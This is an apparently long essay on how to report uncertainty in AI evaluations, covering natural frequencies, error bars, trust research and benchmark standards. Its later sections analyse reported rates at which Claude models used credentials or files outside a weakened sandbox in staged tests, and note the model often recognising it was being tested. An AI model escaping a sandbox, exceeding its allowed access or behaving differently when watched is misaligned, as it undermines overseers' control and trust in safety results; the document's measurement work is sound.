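The section on AI-text detectors turned error rates into counts of essays. In the best-known test of this technique, *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (1995), Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems in different formats. One problem was about breast cancer screening. In percentages, 1% of women have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. In counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. The students had to work out how many of the women who test positive have cancer. The answer is 8 out of 103, or about 8%.

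The students solved 16% of the problems when the numbers were given as percentages and 46% when they were given as counts. A problem counted as solved only if the answer was right and the written working showed a correct method.

Counts make the calculation easier because they already include the base rate. There are only 8 true positives because cancer is rare among the 1,000 women, so the reader just adds 8 and 95. The 80% figure is the same however rare cancer is, so the reader has to multiply it by the base rate.

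This works only if all the counts start from the same group. Pangram's claimed error rate of 1 in 24,000 looks like a count but leaves out the base rate. Rewording a probability as a percentage of people doesn't help either. In a second study, with 15 students, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that the students did no better with "1% of women" than with "a probability of 1%".

Later results were less impressive. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, cited in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018), found that people solved 4% of such problems with probabilities and 24% with counts, so they still failed about three quarters of the time. Weber and colleagues found that many people converted the counts back into probabilities and got stuck. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) tested 342 college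 students and found that counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. For other readers, it is probably safer to print the answer too, for example that 99 of 189 flagged students are innocent.

Professionals also benefit from counts, though perhaps not equally. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians reached the right answer 46% of the time when given counts. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015) tested 181 executives and 259 business students on problems such as working out which supplier a defective part came from.

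| Group | Correct with percentages | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | 14.6% | 40.5% |
| Executives | 26.6% | 36.2% |

The gain for executives was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). The result is compatible with anything from a very slight loss to a gain of about 20 points, so it doesn't show that counts fail to help executives. But the gain was significantly smaller than the students'. Hoffrage and colleagues suggest that executives may rely more on intuition from similar problems at work, but call this explanation highly speculative.

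They also asked 91 of the students about Bayes' rule, the formula for such problems. Although 69% had heard of it, only 12% could write it down, and having heard of it made no detectable difference to their answers.

### Words such as "likely"

Many reports describe probabilities in words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives these words fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports on people in 24 countries. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

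AI reports rarely define such words. When the biology trial's abstract uses "substantially", one reader may imagine a tenfold increase and another a 20% increase, and both will think they have understood the result.

### What an error bar stands for

An error bar is a line through a point on a chart that shows how uncertain the value is, but its length can represent different measures. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles published in the journal Nature Methods in 2012. The bars showed the standard error in 49% of cases, and in 42% they showed the standard deviation, which measures how far individual results typically lie from the average. Only one case showed a 95% confidence interval.

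Researchers misread error bars too. Hofman and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Belia and colleagues asked researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to position error bars on a chart. Most didn't understand how overlap between the bars relates to statistical significance. In a similar study, researchers and graduate students judged a list of false statements about confidence intervals and, on average, endorsed more than half.

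The correct relation depends on which kind of bar the chart shows. Suppose two models take separate tests and their scores have the same standard error. The p-values include gaps in either direction.

| Bars that just touch | Gap between the scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error either way | 2 standard errors | 0.16 |
| 95% confidence intervals | 3.9 standard errors | 0.006 |

The gap in the first row could easily be luck, but the gap in the second almost certainly isn't, so a reader who applies the same rule to both charts will be wrong about at least one of them.

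### The case for 95% intervals on AI charts

Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies usually plot standard error bars, if they plot error bars at all. A bar of one standard error either way has only about a 68% chance of containing the true score, but according to Arawjo, people treat it as nearly certain to contain it.

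Suppose one model scores 80% on 500 questions and another scores 84% on 500 different ones. The difference has a p-value of 0.10, which doesn't meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Bars of one standard error would still make the second model look clearly better, because they run from 78.2% to 81.8% for the first model and from 82.4% to 85.6% for the second, and so don't overlap. The 95% intervals are about twice as wide and do overlap, so they would make a reader more cautious.

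The wider bars can instead lead readers to miss a real difference. In the earlier comparison of 80% with 86%, the 95% intervals overlapped even though the difference was statistically significant. Arawjo accepts this risk and considers some extra caution justified, because benchmarks are imperfect measures anyway. That caution is reasonable for a buyer who would otherwise pay more for a lead that may not exist, but less so for a safety official, who might dismiss a real increase in a dangerous ability.

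Poor labeling of error bars is a simpler problem. Arawjo found that Scale AI plotted error bars without stating what they were, and that Anthropic described how it had calculated some of its error bars but not what they showed. METR's time-horizon graph was the only example Arawjo had found with 95% intervals, and its error bars were almost too faint to see.

### The average and the individual case

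Even a correctly labelled 95% interval can make an effect look bigger than it is. Hofman and colleagues showed this with an invented game in which players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder slides 100 metres on average, and a special one slides 104. Individual slides vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both boulders.

The researchers based their charts on 1,000 slides of each boulder. The standard error of each average is therefore 15.3/√1000, or about 0.5 metres, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1 metre either side of the average. This interval measures uncertainty about the average, so it narrows with more slides. About 95% of single slides fall within 30 metres of the average, a range called the 95% prediction interval. That range would be about as wide after a million slides, because individual slides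 would vary just as much.

A player with the special boulder beats one with the standard boulder only 57% of the time. Yet the two boulders look completely different on a chart with confidence intervals, while their bars overlap almost entirely on a chart with prediction intervals, even though both charts are accurate.

Hofman and colleagues showed one chart or the other to people recruited online and analysed 1,743 answers. These are the averages for people whose caption matched their chart:

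| What the chart showed | Estimated chance of winning | Price people would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals | 86% | 80 Ice Dollars |
| 95% prediction intervals | 67% | 50 Ice Dollars |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 Ice Dollars |

Cohen's *d* is a common measure of effect size that divides the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation of individual answers. It was 1.29 for the estimated chance of winning, which is very large. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption reduced it to 0.40, so the caption helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

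A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added two charts. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the vertical axis to cover the full range of single slides, which helped a little. The other was an animation that showed random single slides of each boulder, one after another, and it worked about as well as the prediction intervals. Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) tested similar animations on a different task in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*. Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

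Readers can easily make the same mistake with AI results. METR's interval of 2% to 39% for the developers' slowdown describes the average over all jobs, and some individual jobs may have gone much faster with AI and others much slower. Similarly, if one model scores 80% and another 86% on a million questions, their confidence intervals will be narrow and far apart. But if the models' errors are unrelated, only the better model will be right on 17% of the questions and only the worse one on 11%, while on the other 72% both will be right or both wrong.

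The right interval depends on the reader's decision. Someone who will play a game once, or hand over one important task, needs to see the spread of individual outcomes. A company that will run a million similar tasks mostly cares about the average, so it needs the confidence interval.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Companies and journalists may leave out intervals because they fear that including them will reduce readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some of the 1,122 participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

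The researchers combined the results of the four online experiments. The table gives the change in trust, as Cohen's *d*, compared with readers who saw no statement of uncertainty.

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If we pick one random reader who saw only the number and another who also saw the range, the first will trust the number more about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. If the second reader saw the vague statement instead of the range, the figure is about 65%. Some loss of trust in the number is appropriate, since an uncertain number deserves less trust than a certain one. The main worry is loss of trust in the source, and the range had almost no effect on that.

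The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain to readers but had no detectable effect on their trust in the number or in the statisticians.

Adding the word "estimated" to a number did not make readers see it as less certain, so the word is no substitute for a range. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. People notice that a range exists but have trouble judging whether it is wide. A reader may therefore react much the same way to a range of 5 to 66 hours as to one of 11 to 13 hours, unless the writer explains what the width means.

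Later studies found mostly similar results. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people in 12 countries a figure for how many older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not change trust in the source, while a vague statement of uncertainty could lower both. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source.

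An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges made the source seem honest and competent to 25% to 49% of participants in some early studies, and dishonest or incompetent to 8% to 20%. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) links such differences to whether the evidence fits what people already believe. Van der Bles and colleagues had earlier looked for a similar pattern with attitudes to immigration and found none.

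Disagreement among experts is different from a margin of error. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined 43 articles and found that such disagreement had a small negative effect (*d* = −0.12), while admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09). An article that presents a wide interval as a disagreement between researchers may therefore lose trust that it would have kept by reporting only the interval.

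### From one AI answer to the next

Many people form their view of an AI system from a few answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people infer from such answers. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. For each judgement, a person saw whether one question had been answered correctly and predicted whether another would be.

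People generalised from a model's answers in consistent ways, but the models didn't always perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to trust them with. A strong model's impressive answers can encourage people to use it for tasks where it still fails.

The models in that study are now old, and the participants judged single answers rather than published scores. But the headlines about Apple's puzzle study similarly overgeneralized from a few failures.

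### How far the findings carry over

None of the experiments described here on number formats, charts or trust used AI evaluations as material. Only Hoffrage and colleagues recruited executives, and no experiment specifically recruited policymakers or journalists.

Counts and error bars probably affect readers of AI evaluations in the same direction as in these experiments, because the arithmetic is the same whether a test looks for cancer or for AI-written essays, and students, physicians and researchers all had trouble with it. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Counts raised the share of correct answers by 30 percentage points among the Salzburg students and by about 10 among executives. Professionals may also have more time and stronger reasons to get an answer right than someone paid a dollar for an online survey.

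The findings on trust are harder to apply to AI companies, because the sources in those experiments were mostly official statisticians or unnamed experts, who had nothing to sell. If an AI company publishes a wide interval around its own safety score, readers might think it more honest than its rivals, or they might suspect it of hiding a bad result.

### Tested formats and untested advice

These formats have done better than an alternative in experiments:

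| Format | Compared with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counts that start from one group | Percentages | Most people still get the answer wrong |
| A number beside a word such as "likely" | The word alone | Tested on climate statements |
| A numerical range | A vague statement of uncertainty | Readers hardly react to its width |
| Prediction intervals or animated samples | Confidence intervals | Readers still overrate small effects |

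Smaller changes to a chart may matter less. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared eight chart designs and found that marking the average only slightly biased people's estimates and decisions.

Arawjo supports the use of 95% intervals on AI charts with sound arithmetic and studies of other kinds of chart. Arawjo also proposes a "smudge plot", which shows the 95% interval as a solid block that fades out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits, so that readers don't treat the end of the interval as a sharp cutoff. In 2014 Correll and Gleicher found that people drew more accurate conclusions from a similar design than from bar charts with error bars. Their design assumed bell-shaped data, which small AI benchmarks often lack, and Arawjo cites no test of the smudge plot itself.

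## What an evaluation report should say

Readers can use a range or a count only if a report gives one, and papers that introduce benchmarks usually don't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that presented benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of them, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What 445 benchmark papers left out

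The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model cut those to 522, and 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445. On the 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The decimal in 16.0% therefore means little, but this much disagreement is unlikely to turn 16% into a majority.

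Even a correctly calculated margin of error would be hard to interpret for many of these benchmarks, because only 17.1% included any randomly chosen questions. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 53.4% of the papers included evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

Specialists in measurement wrote the review, but even they used the wrong denominator for one of their own findings. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, which is about 166 papers, or 37% of the total. A few pages later, Bean and colleagues gave the 47.8% as a share of all the benchmarks. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the paper, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), then claimed that around half of the benchmarks tested abstract ideas "without clearly defining what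 those terms mean". But most of the papers did define what they were testing, even if some of the definitions were contested.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. Benchmark builders should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of any reused questions, and plan for test questions leaking into training data. They should also report uncertainty, study the errors models make, and justify the claim that the test measures the intended ability.

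The checklist is for people who build benchmarks, but ministers and journalists more often see results in a company's system card. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows how unevenly these cards report uncertainty. It describes the model's results on election integrity as slightly lower than its predecessor's "but within the margin of error", so readers know not to worry about the difference. It also describes the rate of harmless responses as "slightly lower", but without mentioning a margin of error.

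Definitions can be as hard to find as margins of error. The card for Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema explains that an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 and Anthropic counted scores of 6 or more. A cutoff of 5 or 7 would have produced a different percentage, but readers couldn't tell that from the headline figure. cheema also found the wording confusing and the disclosure incomplete.

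### What the standards ask for, and whom they bind

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted a guide to running benchmarks. The guide is meant for voluntary adoption and was open for comments until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers at Princeton University, who had tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, replied in *NIST benchmark reliability* that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient". They wanted evaluators to make reliability an aim of the test from the start.

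*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a second NIST publication, addresses a more basic confusion between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on the much larger set of similar questions that are not in the test.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model always gets 70 of them right, always gets 20 wrong, and answers the other 10 correctly half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 75%, which is also the best estimate of its generalized accuracy, but the two figures have very different 95% margins of error.

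| | Each question asked once | Each question asked ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on benchmark accuracy | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Margin on generalized accuracy | 8.5 points | 8.0 points |

As with the cheating table, repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. A tester who reports "75%, plus or minus 1 point" is right about these 100 questions, but a buyer who will ask other questions needs a margin eight times as wide.

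Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model to estimate the difficulty of each question along with the performance of each model. They tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, according to the summary *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*. The method also separates variation due to the questions from chance differences in a model's answers, so a tester can see whether to add questions or run the same ones more times.

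Tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons have a more detailed standard, which is also voluntary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists 28 reporting criteria in six categories, with examples of reporting that it presents as exemplary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored companies' published reports against the standard and recorded the best existing practice for each criterion, so that developers could copy from one another. It left out studies of people working with AI because this version of the standard doesn't cover them. The standard would therefore not apply to the biology trial with 153 novices.

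The European Union comes closest to a binding rule. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's obligations some other way.

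The code's safety chapter calls for signatories to run evaluations that have internal validity (the result is correct for the test set-up), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere) and reproducibility, and to make a serious effort to elicit the model's full capabilities. Signatories describe the results in a model report for the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. A regulator can therefore know much more than a journalist, who may have to rely on the quality of that summary.

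### Rewriting one result

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. One of its safety tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The next day, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) included "in controlled tests" in its description but not in its headline. The headline of *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) was similar. Neither headline includes the model used for comparison. "Fewer" is certainly right compared with Mythos 5, but not compared with Opus 5.5.

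*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test had more than 1,800 scenarios and gives a rate for Sonnet 5.5. The table uses the Wilson method with an assumed total of exactly 1,800 scenarios.

| Model | Rate | Scenarios out of 1,800 | 95% interval, if all scenarios are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | 2.4–4.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | 2.6–4.2% |
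| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | 4.2–6.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | 37–41% |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about three or four scenarios, so the test can't distinguish them. The scenarios are probably also clustered, which would make the true intervals wider. In Siren, a separate Anthropic test, about 1,700 scenarios come from only 26 environments. If the test in the table also had 26 environments, and each model always behaved the same way within an environment, the 1,800 scenarios would count as only 26 independent observations. Even then, the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would be about 3.5 standard errors.

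The lead over Sonnet 5.5 is much less secure. It is about 3 standard errors if the scenarios are independent. But with about 70 scenarios per environment, a correlation of only 0.02 between scenarios in the same environment would reduce it to 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The 3.1% can't be compared directly with the results from Siren, which used different scenarios and counted a different behaviour from the one Anthropic counted. Two weeks after the release, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reported that recent Claude models reached outside a weakened sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. Putting the two results side by side could wrongly suggest that the problem had grown tenfold in a fortnight. In Siren, a model can reach outside without misusing what it finds. Faisal reports that in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios,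 the newest models went on to use outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

Here is a version of the 3.1% result for a minister or an editor, in 116 words:

> Anthropic tested its AI model Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 staged scenarios in a computer environment with deliberately weak security. In about 31 of every 1,000, the model used login details or files from outside that environment. Allowing for chance, the range is at least as wide as 24 to 40. The older Mythos 5 did so in about 390 of every 1,000, a gap far too large to be luck. Another model, Opus 5.5, did so in 33, which is too close to Mythos 5.2's result to say which model is better. The scenarios do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 also often suspects it is being tested, and the result might be different in a test it did not recognise.

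The conditions come before the number because editors tend to cut from the end. The word "staged" appears again in the second sentence in case someone quotes only that sentence. The first word names the company, so readers know Anthropic was testing its own product.

The summary uses the phrase "used login details or files" where a headline would probably say "escaped". Only the longer phrase matches what the testers counted, and it distinguishes the 3.1% from Siren's much higher figures. The summary also leaves out "only", "just" and "low", because whether 31 in 1,000 is small depends on what the model could reach.

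All three rates are counts out of 1,000, a format that did better than percentages in experiments. The range starts with "at least" because 24 to 40 accounts for chance in the choice of scenarios but not for clustering. Giving a numerical range reduces readers' trust very little.

Mythos 5 is called the "older" model here rather than the "previous" one because Mythos 5.1 came between it and the new model. Faisal gives no figure for Mythos 5.1 on this test, but on Siren its misuse rate was 12.7%, about half of Mythos 5's 25.8%. Comparing a new model with one from two versions ago makes the latest change look bigger than it was, and readers can't allow for that unless they know a version was skipped.

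The summary also keeps Opus 5.5, because without it a minister might conclude that Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's best-behaved model. It omits Sonnet 5.5 because that comparison would require explaining clustering.

The summary doesn't mention Claude Fable 5.2, the version most people can use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The result is probably relevant to Fable, but a longer report would have to explain how the safeguards might change it.

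### A template

The summary has six parts, and they would suit most evaluation results.

| Part | What to write | For Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the system did, in words that match what the testers counted | Used login details or files from outside its environment |
| Denominator | What the percentage is a percentage of, and how many there were | Staged scenarios, more than 1,800 |
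| Range | The interval, and which kinds of error it leaves out | At least 24 to 40 per 1,000, before allowing for clustering |
| Conditions | Who ran the test, and what made the behaviour more or less likely | Anthropic, with deliberately weak security |
| What the result does not show | The wrong conclusion that readers are most likely to draw | How often this happens in ordinary use |
| What would change the conclusion | A result that would prove the claim wrong or out of date | A different rate in a test that the model fails to recognise |

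The denominator needs the most care, because a correct one can still mislead. In a document about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is a single model response, and an agent can produce hundreds in one session. If each session has 100 completions and no more than one such action, the actions could still occur in almost one session in 100, so a company that deploys agents would want the rate per session.

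A large denominator can also make a search seem more thorough than it was. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, but most received only an automatic scan for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total.

Test conditions can affect a result more than the choice of model. In the Siren tests, O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Faisal reports that stating the sandbox's rules plainly in the instructions was enough to cut it by 68% to 96%. Readers will therefore find it hard to apply a rate to their own systems if the report omits the instructions used in the test. Anthropic's account of the accident at AISI is a better example, because it gives the count, the internet access and the disabled safeguards in one paragraph.

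### Software that does the calculations

Many testers don't know which statistical method suits their data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) introduced evalstats, a free program that chooses a method based on the type and amount of data. The tester supplies a spreadsheet with one row per result, and the program prints 95% intervals, comparisons between each pair of models, and groups of models that are statistically tied.

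Arawjo chose the methods by simulating evaluations with known answers. The simulations led to a warning against bootstrapped intervals, a common alternative to the bell-curve formula, for tests with fewer than 100 items. evalstats does not calculate any statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items, which is a sensible limit.

The program can also correct for errors by an AI grader. In its simplest form, the correction is

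corrected average = AI grader's average on all answers + average of (human score − AI score) on the answers that people also graded

Suppose the AI grader gives 1,000 answers an average of 72 points. People grade 50 of those answers and give them an average of 70, while the AI gave the same 50 an average of 74. The AI's average was 4 points higher than theirs, so the corrected average for all 1,000 is 72 − 4 = 68.

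Researchers often skip this step if their AI grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". A small, steady bias can cause this. Suppose two writing tools are equally good, but one writes longer essays, and the grader gives those essays 2 extra points. With 1,000 essays per tool and a standard deviation of 10 points in the scores, the false gap is 4.5 standard errors. If a less consistent grader had the same bias but a standard deviation of 30 points, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, which is usually too small to count as statistically significant.

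Arawjo left the quality of the test out of scope. Software that reads a spreadsheet can't determine whether the answers leaked or the tasks resemble real work. It also can't detect that 70 scenarios share an environment if the spreadsheet has no column for it. Its output could fill the "range" row of the template and help with the claim, but people have to write the rest.

### Objections

Many people who write these reports expect others to leave out the caveats when they repeat the results, as happened with METR's 19% slowdown. A caveat is harder to drop when it is part of the claim than when it has its own paragraph, because a phrase like "in staged scenarios" describes part of what happened. Testers can also write the headline themselves instead of leaving it to someone with little time.

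Nobody has tested the 116 words above on ministers or editors, but a small trial would cost little. The writer could show a draft to ten people and ask how often the model behaves as reported in ordinary use. Anyone who answers "3% of the time" has misread the draft. If 30% of readers would make that mistake, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will.

A report can include all six parts without leaking test questions into training data or giving away dangerous details. The summary of the Mythos 5.2 result, for example, doesn't describe how the model got out. Under the STREAM guidance, a report on chemical or biological tests can replace sensitive details with a statement from a third party.

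In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Since outsiders can't check hidden questions for faults, the organisation that holds them should at least publish how many questions there are, how it chose them and who checked the answers.

Most of the template costs nothing to fill in, because testers already know their denominator and conditions. Larger tests can be very expensive, but a wide interval doesn't always call for one. To distinguish a rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3% with 80% power, Anthropic would need about 120,000 independent scenarios for each model. Paying for that would be wasteful when testers can report the result as a tie. The money is better spent where the answer would change a decision, as with the biology trial.

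The hardest objection to answer is that companies choose what to publish. A company could fill in all six parts honestly for a flattering test and never mention an unflattering one. Outside reviewers help, but they often work on the company's terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own evaluation, Anthropic had the chance to edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

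Both disclosures appear at the top of the page, where readers can take them into account. They don't show what a less cooperative company would have removed. A firmer remedy is to commit to a fixed set of tests before anyone knows the results, so that readers can notice a missing number. Anthropic now runs Siren on every new Claude model before release. It has no obligation to publish the results each time in the same format, but if it did, a gap in the series would be hard to overlook.
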